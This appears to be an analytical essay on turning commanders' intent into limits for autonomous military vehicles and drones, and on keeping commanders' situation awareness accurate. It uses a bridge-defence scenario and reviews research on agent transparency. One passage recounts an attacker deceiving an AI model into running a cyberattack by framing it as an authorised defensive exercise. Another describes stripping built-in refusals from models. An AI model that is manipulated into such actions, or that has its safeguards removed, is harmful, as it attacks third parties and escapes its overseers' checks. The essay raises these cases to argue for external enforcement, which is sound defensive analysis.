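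If the captain must approve fire, the vehicles hold their fire whenever the link fails. An enemy who realises this can jam the link to stop both vehicles from firing, then drive a real attack across the bridge. A commander who finds that risk too great could authorise fire in advance for a narrow case, such as against a vehicle that is already shooting when no civilians are in view. The autonomous vehicles' software would then have to recognise that case correctly, even in dust.

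## Turning a commander's intent into machine limits

A captain who wants to let a ground vehicle fire while its radio link is down, even in one narrow case, must describe that case beforehand in terms the vehicle's software can apply. But officers write intent for human readers, who can fill in what the writer leaves out. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, expects commander's intent to become decisive if AI pushes war beyond the speed of human thought. It would then matter a great deal how much of that intent is preserved when it is converted into instructions a machine can follow.

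### The parts of a machine-readable order

A goal specifies what the software should increase or preserve, such as how much of the north road the drones can see. A hard constraint rules out an action regardless of its benefits. For example, it may forbid firing into a marked area, at a certain class of target or after a certain time. Weights set how much of one goal the machine may give up for another. A confidence threshold sets how confident the software must be in a judgement before acting on it, and further conditions set when it should ask a person or stop.

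A simple planner discards every action that breaks a hard constraint, scores the rest and picks the highest. With two goals, the score of an action $a$ is

$$\text{score}(a) = w\,g_1(a) + (1-w)\,g_2(a)$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ measure how well the action serves each goal, from 0 to 1, and $w$ is the weight on $g_1$. The planner then checks its confidence and the conditions for asking before it acts.

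Suppose a drone can either watch the north road or circle the village. Watching the road scores 0.9 for warning of an attack and 0.2 for spotting civilians, while circling the village scores 0.5 and 0.7. With a weight of 0.7 on warning and 0.3 on spotting civilians, the road scores higher overall, 0.69 to 0.56. With equal weights, the village scores higher, 0.60 to 0.55. The drone's choice therefore depends on whether the weight on warning is above or below about 0.56, and officers don't normally specify such weights in their orders.

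The difference between a weight and a hard constraint matters most for civilians. If the software treats harm to them only as a heavily weighted penalty, a large enough military gain will outweigh it and the software will fire. The machine would then be making a judgement about proportionality that belongs to the captain. No military gain can override a hard constraint. But several hard constraints together can rule out every available action, so the order also has to specify what the machine does in that case.

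### One order, line by line

Suppose the captain gives the machines a five-line order at noon. The table shows one plausible translation, with invented numbers.

| The captain's order | A machine version | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the bridge open until the convoy has crossed at dusk. | Goal: nothing stands on the roadway for more than 60 seconds. End at 18:30. | A late convoy still needs the bridge at 18:45. An empty roadway under mortar fire counts as open. |
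| Do not harm the villagers. | Constraint: no firing within 150 metres of any unarmed person the cameras detect. | People inside a van do not count. Neither does harm without shooting, such as blocking their way out. |
| Watch the road and the village, but the road matters more. | Weights: 0.7 on warning of an attack, 0.3 on spotting civilians. | "More" is now 0.7 all afternoon, even after families set out. |
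| Fire only with my approval, unless a vehicle is already shooting and no civilians are in view. | Constraint: no firing without approval. Exception: at least 95 per cent confidence that the vehicle is shooting, and no civilian detected for 30 seconds. | A camera covered in dust detects no civilians either. |
| If in doubt, ask me. | Ask when confidence in a label is below 90 per cent. Hold fire until an answer comes. | The software can be sure and wrong. It has no doubts about captured trucks if it has no information about them. |

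Some of these losses are easy to repair. The captain can replace 18:30 with the moment the last convoy vehicle leaves the bridge and require a clear camera view before "no civilians" counts as true.

The loss of purpose is harder to repair. Suppose a family's cart loses a wheel in the middle of the bridge at half past five. A lieutenant who knows the aim is to get the convoy across would send soldiers to lift the cart aside. The ground vehicle's software detects a blocked roadway and people it must not shoot near, but it has no helpful action on its list because the translation reduced the order's purpose to the condition of the road surface.

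Software that runs on a language model can do better because it can read the whole order and suggest actions that nobody listed. Annett and Giordano's (2025) doubts about machines and intent are probably out of date for drafting a plan, but language models still perform unevenly. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, cites test results in which one Anthropic model solved a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A model may interpret the captain's purpose correctly and still get one line of the order wrong. A sensible arrangement would have a language model draft the limits, an officer check them and a simpler program enforce them.

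Writing for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli argues that a separate mechanism, ideally anchored in hardware, should enforce limits between an AI model's decision and the action, because an enemy may be able to persuade a model to ignore any rule that exists only inside it. His main example is a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-linked attacker persuaded an AI model that it was running an authorised defensive exercise and used it against roughly thirty organisations. Under his proposal, the system would wait a set time for authorisation before a high-stakes action and abort if none came. The operator would deal with only four outcomes: act, hand to a human, hold or abort.

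A separate program could enforce the captain's time limit with only a clock. Separation protects both this limit and "no civilians in view" from persuasion, but the second would be harder to enforce because the program would depend on the same dusty camera as the model and could act on the same bad data.

Oktenli also warns that harmless steps can add up to serious harm. The captain's limits may let one ground vehicle move up to the south end of the bridge and let the other cross and stop at the north end. Each move is permissible, but together they could trap families on the bridge. Checking each action separately would miss this, so the captain also needs limits on situations, such as a rule that one end of the bridge always stays clear for people on foot, though somebody still has to think of that rule.

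### SYNTHComm's spectral model

Annett and Giordano want intent to govern a machine continuously, and in Breaking Defense they offer a mathematical model of how it could. They treat the system's behaviour as a spectrum, $A(f)$, sorted by how fast its parts change. The frequency $f$ is low for things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and high for quick reactions to local conditions. A weighting function, $W(f)$, sets how strongly each part comes through, given the mission's priorities, the acceptable risk and the circumstances. The resulting behaviour is

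$$S(f) = W(f)\cdot A(f)$$

The equaliser on a stereo works in the same way, letting a listener turn down the treble and leave the bass alone. With invented numbers, a ground vehicle's behaviour might look like this:

| Part of the behaviour | $A$ | $W$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: guard the bridge from the south bank | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Medium: move to a better position every few minutes | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
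| Fast: react to what the cameras have just detected | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

The fast part shrinks from 35 to 13 per cent of the total, so the vehicle keeps to its long-term task and reacts less to each new detection. Annett and Giordano would let circumstances either raise or lower the weight on fast reactions.

This kind of filter could work for steering. A sensor can record the vehicle's heading ten times a second, and a Fourier transform can split the record into slow and fast swings. Multiplying the fast swings by 0.25 then reduces a swing of 8 degrees to 2 degrees. Engineers have used similar filters for decades.

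The meaning of $A$ is much less clear when the behaviour is choosing a target, and Annett and Giordano give neither a unit for it nor a way to measure it. Speed of change is also a poor guide to authority. If the software mislabels the truck and never revises the label, the error stays constant and passes at full weight. The captain's order to cease fire is a sudden change, and much of it falls in the range that $W$ turns down. The designers could exempt cease-fire orders, but the vehicle would then be obeying a rule that identifies such orders, and their speed of change would be irrelevant.

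Annett and Giordano don't specify who chooses the numbers in $W$. They write that authority moves to the people who design and calibrate the "decision environments", which could mean the captain, a staff officer or a contractor. They also don't give weights for the five levels of autonomy they had set out a month earlier. Since $W$ varies with circumstances, part of the software also has to classify them. If it wrongly classifies the villagers as gone, it may raise the weight on fast reactions, and the classification error would then loosen the limit that was supposed to contain such errors.

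Then the 0.2 has to become a decision. A vehicle can drive at a fifth of its top speed, but it can't fire a fifth of a shot. No commander would accept reading 0.2 as a one-in-five chance of firing. The obvious remedy is a threshold $T$, with the vehicle firing only if $W \cdot A \ge T$, which is the same as

$$A \ge \frac{T}{W}$$

With $W = 0.25$ and $T = 0.15$, the vehicle fires whenever $A$ is at least 0.6, so it fires at 0.8. With $T = 0.3$, $A$ would have to reach 1.2, so a vehicle whose $A$ cannot exceed 1 never fires. The decision depends only on the ratio $T/W$, which the captain might as well set directly, though the published model does not include $T$.

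The definitions are also inconsistent. In the body of the essay, $S$ is the resulting behaviour, but in the figure caption $S$ stands for supervisory constraints and $f$ for variation in operational conditions. According to the caption, influence also shifts from supervision to autonomous response as conditions become more dynamic. At the bridge, that would make supervision weakest during the 40 seconds when the captain needs it most.

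Annett and Giordano's group is now applying fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "civilians are near" can be true to a degree, say 0.7. This approach suits controlling a vehicle's speed or its distance from a crowd, which can change gradually. Designers would still need a rule that turns the degree into a yes-or-no decision about firing.

As of early December 2026, there were no known data on the equation and no known working version of it. *AI Versus AI* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) proposes and defines SYNTHComm as a command framework, and *SYNTHComm* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) proposes it again as a model in which human intent and responsibility stay primary. The latest essay, *The Evolution of the Loop* (Chauhan, 2026), was posted in October on the US Army's Mad Scientist blog and still presents it as a proposal. The underlying idea, that slow purposes should limit fast reactions,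 is reasonable. Researchers could test it by running the same simulated vehicle with and without the weighting, and counting how often it breaks its limits and how often it reacts too late.

### Authorising actions before the event

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes setting out the commander's authority in a document instead of a formula. She bases the document on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would want or refuse if they could no longer decide. In an "advance control directive", a commander authorises a machine's actions for a period when it will be out of contact or acting too fast for anyone to follow.

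Most of the work happens before the commander signs the directive. The commander runs through simulations with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. The simulations slow down fast systems, such as cyber defences, so that people can examine each decision, and speed up slow ones, such as a vessel on a long undersea patrol, so that their attention doesn't wander. The team uses the results to set the permitted actions and the conditions that trigger them. In the field, the machine compares what it senses with the scenarios in the directive, carries out the matching action and sends back a record when it regains contact.

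Devitt lists nine indicative items for the directive. It describes the machine, the conditions the machine is fit for and the missions it may carry out. It sets out the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which function. It also covers safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and the records needed for a later review.

As with a patient's consent, whether a signed directive is valid depends on how the person reached the decision. The commander must decide freely, without coercion, manipulation or automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. The commander also needs all the relevant facts about this particular deployment, and the consent fails if somebody supplies only the facts that serve an agenda. Finally, the commander must be capable of the task, which includes reasoning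 about probabilities and hypothetical cases and knowing the machine's logic and when it halts. Devitt notes that care directives carry more legal weight after sustained conversations with experts than after a single talk.

By this standard, a captain who receives a finished list of permissions at noon and ticks every box has not consented. But few captains could spend days in simulation before holding a bridge. A higher staff might prepare a general directive for bridge defence months earlier and leave a few entries for the captain to fill in. This would fit Devitt's suggestion that higher commanders understand each directive below them and accept ultimate responsibility, though it doesn't settle how far anyone can answer for limits set months before.

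Devitt herself raises the most serious objection, that circumstances change. She reports that after more than forty years of care directives, a large body of evidence does not link them to the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and earlier conversations rarely cover the combination of problems that arises. War is similarly unpredictable. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a person, can be restricted to functions that planners can foresee, and will not change its mind about the agreement.

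Restricting the functions does help. But a machine could make the problem worse because it keeps following its instructions, whereas a doctor or relative can question a medical directive that plainly no longer fits. When families set out at half past three, the captain's noon permission to return fire may be out of date, but the vehicle would still apply it.

Devitt's scheme already contains part of a remedy, because the machine is supposed to detect differences between what it senses and the baseline information in the directive. The captain could specify that a large difference suspends the permission. For example, if the drones count more than ten people on the north road, the exception for returning fire could lapse until the captain renews it. This works only for changes that somebody thought to measure. An expiry time limits the damage from other changes, because a permission that lasts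 an hour can be at most an hour out of date.

### Setting a threshold or commanding a subordinate

*Untying the OODA Loop* (White, 2026) reduces much of the commander's advance decision to one number, the confidence level a prediction must pass before software acts on it automatically. White, of the US Army War College, sees the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting collapsing into this "predict-act" process. Phalanx, a gun that defends ships, and Israel's Iron Dome already work this way against incoming threats. White would have commanders require near-certainty in an ambiguous crisis and accept less in fast defensive action, where delay can be fatal. When uncertain, the automated system would default to restraint.

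Elementary decision theory gives a reason for moving the threshold. Let $p$ be the probability that a vehicle is attacking, $c_f$ the harm done by firing at one that is not, and $c_h$ the harm done by holding fire against one that is. The expected harm is $(1-p)c_f$ from firing and $p\,c_h$ from holding. Firing does less expected harm only when

$$p > \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_h}$$

If firing wrongly is nine times as bad as holding wrongly, the threshold is 90 per cent. Against a missile, where holding wrongly might be four times as bad as firing wrongly, it is 20 per cent. When families come up behind the truck, $c_f$ rises, and at 99 times $c_h$ the threshold is 99 per cent. The formula can also be used to work out the ratio that a threshold implies. A captain who accepts a threshold of 70 per cent is treating an attack on an innocent vehicle as only about 2.3 times as bad as letting an attacker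 through. Many captains would object if they were told this, so a staff should write down the assumed $c_f$ and $c_h$ next to the threshold.

White's threshold provides a rule for turning a number into an action, which SYNTHComm's equation lacks. The rule still depends on trustworthy confidence scores and on someone recognising which kind of situation the force is in. This can be difficult because the first shots of an accidental clash can look like the start of an attack. It also matters whether the confidence score refers to the type of vehicle or to what the vehicle is doing.

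Machines on opposing sides can also interact in harmful ways even when each side has set sensible thresholds. White cites the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and erased about a trillion dollars of market value in minutes, and fears a similar chain reaction between the military systems of nuclear powers. White therefore wants specialised teams to try to fool their own side's software, and wants surprise audits in which staff reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind a machine's plan.

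Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, argues that officers should command AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves, as subordinates. An agent would first have to qualify on particular tasks. Its mission order would then give the commander's intent and the conditions for aborting, as well as thresholds for escalation. Because an agent has no career to lose and cannot have criminal intent in law, the commander would bear all the risk.

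Nichols's evidence comes from a system in his basement, where dozens of agents running on six graphics cards and a stack of small computers try to buy underpriced AI hardware before scalpers do. He admits that nobody else audits the agents and that a failure costs only his own money. The project suggests that agents can follow written intent in a forgiving task, but it provides little evidence of how they would behave in combat. He proposes a cautious pilot in which half a dozen officers would each command an agentic unit with ten human staff for a year. The units would start with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use physical force.

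Unlike a threshold, an agent that understands the purpose of an order has some chance of dealing with the cart on the bridge. But agents can create other agents and give them tasks that no human wrote, so the captain's intent is translated again at every step. Eight lieutenants would probably misread an order in different ways, but, as Nichols points out, agents running on the same model can fail together.

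Commercial models also come with limits that their makers chose. Nichols removes the built-in refusals from his own models, then re-evaluates them because the removal is imprecise. A commander who fields such a model needs to know which limits it already has, including those set outside the chain of command.

According to Nichols, a national security memorandum of June 2026 ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 to ensure that autonomous systems "respect the chain of command". He reads this as support for treating agents as subordinates, since only something that could break a rule can respect it. Engineers would still have to translate the phrase into machine limits, because it doesn't specify whose orders the machine accepts, how it verifies them, or what it does when two officers disagree.

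The choice between White's method and Nichols's can differ by function. A written order that states its purpose suits the drones' search plan, which the captain can inspect and reverse. Firing needs narrow limits that a separate program can enforce, based on the kind of preparation Devitt describes.

### Reading the order back

Machines need an equivalent of the back briefing. The historian Martin van Creveld wrote that one function of command is to check that recipients have properly understood their orders. Devitt extends this check to machines and would do it during the simulations before deployment.

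Repeating the order proves very little. A program can print "Do not harm the villagers" without a mistake and then fire at a van full of them. The read-back has to come from the limits that the machine will execute, not from the text of the order. If a language model writes the summary, something else has to check that the summary matches those limits. At the bridge, a useful read-back could go like this:

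1. The software shows each line of the order beside the limits it made from that line, and marks every number it supplied itself. The captain discovers that "dusk" has become 18:30.
2. It lists what it cannot detect or do. The captain learns that the cameras do not count people inside a closed van.
3. It works through pairs of cases that differ in one respect, and shows what the vehicle would do in each.
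4. The captain corrects the limits. The software runs the cases again and shows every answer that has changed, including any that the captain did not mean to change, and stores the approved version.

The pairs are needed because there are too many cases to read. Ten yes-or-no conditions give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. In both cases of one pair, a truck is shooting and the camera has detected no civilians for 30 seconds, but the camera is clear in one case and covered in dust in the other. The answer is "fire" both times. The captain expected the dust to change the answer, and so finds the mistake in the fourth line of the order four hours before the truck arrives.

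Correcting it has a drawback, because a vehicle that needs a clear camera image cannot return fire in a dust cloud. But the captain can at least make that choice at noon, with time to think. A full read-back from each of the eight machines could take much of the afternoon, so machines with identical software and limits should share one. After a change, the captain should need to read only the differences.

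A read-back will not reveal a situation that neither the captain nor the software has considered, such as the broken cart. Devitt offers the check as part of a method that states would still have to develop, and no one knows how many ordinary mistakes a read-back would catch. Researchers could test this by planting errors in a set of limits and counting how many officers notice them with and without a read-back.

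## Keeping the commander's picture of the situation accurate

A read-back at noon can show the captain what the machines would do in each case. At four o'clock, the captain also has to recognise which case applies, with eight machines reporting and dust over the road.

### Three levels of awareness

Most research on this problem starts from a model published in 1995 by Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) summarises the model's three levels, each of which depends on the one before. At the bridge, perception means noticing the truck at the north end and the people on the road behind it. Comprehension means understanding that the people are families leaving the village and that the truck is in their way. Projection means foreseeing that they will reach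 the truck within three minutes.

Supervising a machine weakens all three levels. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) bases this on decades of automation research. People who monitor a system notice its failures later than people who operate it, take in information more passively, and need time to reconstruct what the system has been doing before they can step in. A captain flying a drone by hand would have to watch the road to steer, but nothing forces the captain to look when software does the flying. A report that arrives already labeled also gives the captain little reason to work out what the scene means.

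Any time the captain spends reconstructing the situation counts against the 40 seconds. If jamming takes up 15 of them, a captain who needs 20 seconds to read and think can still answer in time, but will be too late if it first takes another 10 seconds to find out why the vehicle is aiming at a truck.

More automation also tends to improve routine performance and lighten the workload, so nobody may notice that the commander's understanding of the situation has weakened until something goes wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the same decline among programmers who supervise coding agents. They lose their understanding of the code they have to review and then struggle to fix even simple faults. Some of this evidence comes from programmers' own accounts.

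### Whose awareness, and of what

Endsley's levels describe what one person knows. Suppose a sergeant watches the drone video while the captain talks to the convoy by radio. The sergeant sees the families and assumes the captain has seen them too. Each knows enough for their immediate task, but the captain, who has to approve the shot, doesn't know about the families. A team's awareness depends on facts reaching whoever needs them for a decision, not on everyone knowing everything, which would be impossible with eight machines.

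Team members also need to know who is doing what. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of US Army experiments, describes a simulated robot mule that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Its display included the software's estimate of what the soldiers were doing. If the software had classified a rest as an ambush, a soldier could have noticed the error before the robot moved to cover.

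As well as a picture of the battlefield, the captain needs one of the machines, including which drones are still reporting, what the ground vehicle is aiming at, and whether the permission to return fire is still in force. Either picture can be good while the other is poor. For example, a captain may know exactly where the families are but not realise that a vehicle has permission to shoot near them. The captain also has to divide attention between the two, and cannot watch the road while reading a status page.

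### What the machine should show

Chen and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, based their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model on Endsley's levels of situation awareness. The model sorts what a machine should display into three levels. "Agent" covers both robots and planning software, and "transparency" is how well a display lets a person understand the agent's intent, reasoning, performance and plans.

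The messages in the middle column below come from early experiments, as quoted in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department. The last column is invented.

| Level | Message in an experiment | Message at the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What the agent is doing and plans to do | "Change to convoy path recommended" | Vehicle 2 is aiming at the truck at the north end. It proposes to fire. 40 seconds left. |
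| 2. Why, and within what constraints | "Activity in area: Dense Fog" | Outline and engine heat match an enemy type. Dust hides any markings. |
| 3. What it predicts, and with what uncertainty | "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" | A hit would stop the truck short of the bridge. 30 per cent chance that it is not an enemy truck. Camera cannot see whether people are near. |

Unlike Endsley's, these levels do not build on one another, so a designer can leave one out. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the predicted outcome. Showing only those two would be risky at the bridge, because a mention of outline and engine heat might remind the captain of the two captured trucks.

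Chen and colleagues expected a clear display of an unreliable machine to reduce trust in it; the model is not meant to make people trust machines more. The researchers also expected extra information to add to the operator's workload, and called for experiments to measure how much.

The 2018 review extended the model to run in both directions, so that the person also gives the agent goals, reasons and predictions. None of the experiments in the review had tested this, but it describes a plan to add controls to the robot mule's display that would let a soldier change the robot's priorities.

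### The Army's experiments

The laboratory and its partners tested the model in three simulations in the mid-2010s. The agents in those simulations predate today's language models by years, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

In the robot mule experiment, each participant watched a virtual landscape for threats while keeping track of the robot through four versions of its display. With all three levels on screen, participants understood the robot's reasons and predicted its next state better than with the first two levels alone. The gain in understanding was modest, with the display accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. Participants reported no extra workload. Adding the robot's uncertainty to its predictions brought no further benefit. The questions were about the robot, so the scores do not show whether participants also understood the surroundings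 better.

The second simulation, reported in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), tested how the amount of explanation an agent gave affected complacency. The agent, RoboLeader, recommended route changes to a person guiding a convoy. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw the reason, and a third saw the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as "1 hour". When participants had little other information about the route, seeing the reason made them less complacent and improved their choices. Adding the report's age removed this benefit. An hour-old report of fog is hard to use because the fog may have cleared. In a follow-up, participants had information about both routes. Explanations didn't help anyone much there, and they seemed to harm the participants most prone to complacency.

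The third simulation, IMPACT, produced the most encouraging results. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues had college students direct uncrewed vehicles defending a base. For each of 24 missions, an agent offered two plans and recommended one. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, report that the recommended plan was correct 63 per cent of the time. The first two columns of results below come from Bhaskara's figures, and the last combines them using that 63 per cent rate.

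| On the screen | Accepted good advice | Rejected bad advice | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons, predictions and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Students who saw only the plan did barely better than the 63 per cent they would have scored by accepting every recommendation without reading it. Seeing the reasons helped students with both good and bad recommendations. The last step helped almost entirely with bad ones, which students rejected 14 percentage points more often. The students took no longer to decide and reported no higher workload.

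Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment, displaying uncertainty separately from the other predictions, and again found the best performance with everything on screen. This time the students took longer to decide. Bhaskara notes that the report omitted the statistical tests for some of these results, and that participants rated the fullest display as less usable. From five such studies, Bhaskara concluded that some explanation usually helps and too much can hurt, but that nobody could yet say which kind to show, or how much.

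### Newer tests, and a less comfortable result

Researchers in Western Australia have since run a series of similar experiments with Australian defence scientists. In the latest study, *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), students picked the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each mission, with advice from software that was right 80 per cent of the time. The fuller display added a graph showing how the software calculated each vehicle's score. The two experiments, with 73 and 88 participants, found no significant overall improvement in how well students told good advice from bad.

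Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled these results with those of four earlier experiments. Across all six, the fuller display did improve accuracy, and it also saved time and reduced workload. But accuracy improved only because people accepted good advice more often. They rejected bad advice no more often than before, and they became more inclined to agree with the software whether its advice was good or bad. For the captain, rejecting bad advice matters most, since the advice may be to fire on the wrong truck.

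This conflicts with the second-to-last column of the IMPACT table. This may be because the IMPACT agent specified what was uncertain, whereas the Australian students had to find the software's errors in a graph. However, a related 2024 paper is titled *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not*. It may matter whether the display identifies what is uncertain. "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" gives a person something to check, unlike "70 per cent". No experiment described here compared the two directly.

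Leaving out a recommendation and showing only the information might encourage people to think for themselves, but it can also lead to worse choices. In a study of 142 students, *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), students chose the right vehicle 85 per cent of the time without a recommendation and 89 per cent with one. They were slightly better at spotting errors in the information without a recommendation, at 94 per cent against 93. The extra information improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it.

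In the same experiment, students took 14.2 seconds to make a correct decision without the extra information and 17.8 seconds with it. However, they took less time with the most detailed display than with the medium one (15.7 seconds against 19.9) and rated its workload lower. The most detailed display used simple symbols to show which factors the software had counted, so students had less to work out. The amount of arithmetic and remembering a display leaves to the reader is therefore probably a better measure of information overload than the amount of information it shows.

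These students all made one decision at a time, at a desk and in no danger. Officers might do better because of their training, or worse if they are under fire.

### Supervising language-model agents

Language models can write an explanation for any action, but a readable explanation does not ensure that people will check it well. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that were writing software, some of it with hidden defects. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but they didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success in finding defects varied a great deal. A captain's confidence after checking a system's explanation may be an equally poor guide to how good the check was.

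Breaking an AI's work into visible steps has had mixed results. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) gave people an AI system for checking factual claims and let some inspect each intermediate step. On average, people using the AI were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the AI alone. But those who saw the steps did as well or better on three tasks in which the AI's advice was misleading.

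These studies involve code and facts, not weapons, and they do not repeat the Army's design. Designers still use a similar structure. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) also sorts what an agent displays into three levels based on Endsley's and calls for interfaces that adapt to the user.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

A common estimate of a person's span of control over robots uses three times. Neglect time, $t_n$, is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time, $t_i$, is how long the operator spends dealing with it. Waiting time, $t_w$, is what the operator loses on each turn before the interaction can start, for example while a video feed loads. The number of machines is then

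$$N = \frac{t_n}{t_i + t_w} + 1$$

Suppose a machine needs 12 seconds of the captain's time, plus 8 seconds of waiting, and can then run alone for 60 seconds. In those 60 seconds the captain can deal with three others, at 20 seconds each. With the first machine, that makes four:

$$N = \frac{60}{12 + 8} + 1 = 4$$

The captain has eight machines and attends to each for 20 seconds in turn, so a full round takes $8 \times 20 = 160$ seconds. After its turn, each machine runs acceptably for 60 seconds, then waits another 80 seconds for the attention it needs, so it is overdue half the time.

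To supervise eight machines, the captain would need ones that can run alone for 140 seconds, or would have to keep each turn under 9 seconds. The captain could also supervise several machines as a group. IMPACT used "plays", ready-made templates that send a group of vehicles on a task with one command. If the six drones form a single search group, the captain has three things to supervise instead of eight. But the captain can no longer rely on supervising the group as one thing if a drone drops out and the group's status still shows "searching", because the status hides the loss.

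An agent such as RoboLeader can also act as an intermediary between the person and the machines. In earlier experiments, it reduced operators' workload and improved their performance. When researchers gave it a high level of autonomy, though, participants showed automation bias.

The formula assumes that machines need attention in an orderly sequence, which Barnes and colleagues consider impractical in much of combat because events are too unpredictable. A single truck can cause two drones and a ground vehicle to need the captain's attention at the same moment. Even four machines can be too many for the 40-second window, because a proposal that arrives just as the captain turns to the other three waits 60 seconds. To answer it in time, the captain would have to interrupt work on the others, which would disrupt the schedule.

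The three times are also averages over very different machines. A drone searching an empty wood might run alone for ten minutes, while an armed vehicle near civilians perhaps should not run alone at all, yet the formula gives the same weight to neglecting either. It also leaves out the time the captain needs for the soldiers, the radio and the convoy, and for combining reports. A captain could give every machine its 12 seconds and still fail to connect the truck that one drone has found with the families another has seen. The result is best treated as an upper limit, and a staff that calculates four machines should probably plan for fewer.

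### Alerts, maps and questions

Alerts save the captain from watching everything. But if each of eight machines sends one every two minutes, an alert arrives every 15 seconds on average, and if each takes 5 seconds of attention, they take up a third of the captain's time. Raising the threshold makes alerts rarer, but the captain may then take silence to mean that all is well. Chen and colleagues write that too many false alarms lead people to ignore a system, and that people who rely on its alerts miss whatever it fails to report.

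A shared map shows locations well and can give the captain and the sergeant the same picture. It is worse at showing reasons or uncertainty, and different designs can use the same visual feature to mean different things. The 2014 report describes one design in which a larger icon means a vehicle will arrive sooner and a more solid icon means it is better suited to the task. Another project in the report uses size and opacity to show uncertainty. An officer who used both could think a small icon meant that a vehicle would arrive later when it meant that a position was uncertain.

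Maps also make old reports look current. One remedy in the 2014 report is to mark where and when a vehicle lost contact and draw the route its software will follow without orders. With these marks for the three silent drones at the bridge, the captain would see where nobody is looking. But each mark adds clutter. One icon design combined five kinds of evidence about risk and trust in a single symbol, and it had so many combinations that users would struggle to remember them.

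The captain can ask for a fact in ordinary language instead of searching through menus. Speech recognition used to be the obstacle. In a 2014 test that Barnes and colleagues describe, commercial software recognised 70 to 80 per cent of spoken commands to a small robot when they came from a short list, but about 5 per cent when the vocabulary was much larger. Speech recognition has improved enormously since then, but the captain still has to think of the question and judge the answer.

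A language model can give poor answers when its sources disagree. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 military scenarios and scored their decisions from 0 to 1. The score of the best performer, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when 40 per cent of the information was missing, and to 0.48 when 40 per cent of the intelligence was contradictory. When information was missing, the models did not reliably become more cautious or ask for clarification. Newer models may do better, but a commander would still want the answer to mention any conflict between reports.

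The way a probability is expressed also affects how people judge it. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 95 to 99 per cent looks slight, but the same rise expressed as odds, from 19 to 1 to 99 to 1, looks fivefold. They advise showing ranges or graphics, and describing military outcomes as chances of success, because people tend to take more risks when a choice is framed as a loss. Describing outcomes this way may suit a route plan, but for a decision to fire, "70 per cent hostile" obscures the chance of error. The captain should also see that about three in ten such trucks would not be hostile.

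### How a summary can hide the evidence

With eight machines reporting, somebody or something has to condense the reports. Suppose that software gives the captain this summary at four o'clock:

> One hostile vehicle at north end of bridge, confirmed by two drones. Confidence 70 per cent. No civilians detected within 150 metres.

It rests on these reports:

| Time | Source | Report |
|---|---|---|
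| 15:40 | Neighbouring unit | Two captured trucks of this type are in use in the area. |
| 15:59 | Drone 4 | Eleven people on foot, 200 metres behind the stationary truck, walking towards it. Link then lost. |
| 16:00 | Drone 1 | Truck. Outline matches enemy type. Markings hidden by dust. |
| 16:00 | Drone 2 | Truck. Outline matches enemy type. Markings hidden by dust. |
| 16:00 | Drone 5 | No people detected. Camera covered in dust. |

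The summary is badly misleading, even though every statement in it is based on a report. The two drones run the same software and looked at the same truck through the same dust, so the second adds very little to the first, yet "confirmed by two drones" suggests independent evidence. The summary also omits the message about captured trucks, perhaps because it came from people and not from a sensor. "No civilians detected" is based on images from a camera that could not have detected any.

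The last sighting of the families is also missing, because they were outside the 150-metre limit at 15:59. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.2 metres a second, they cover 72 metres by 16:00, which puts them about 128 metres from the truck, inside the area where the captain's order forbids firing.

The usual remedy is a button that opens the full reports. Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments suggest this is a weak safeguard. When students could choose between the simple and the fuller display, they chose the fuller one for only 41 per cent of missions. In the second experiment, nearly a quarter never chose it. Students did not choose it more often when told that a mistake would carry a heavy penalty, although the penalty was only a smaller bonus.

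Designers could instead have people do some of the assessment. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), participants who had to attend to the system's intermediate assessments put in more effort but felt less frustrated. Those who also worked with the system's scores for each option, instead of only viewing them, found the task more demanding and more frustrating. Commanders may have time for such work earlier on, but are unlikely to have it in the last 40 seconds before a decision.

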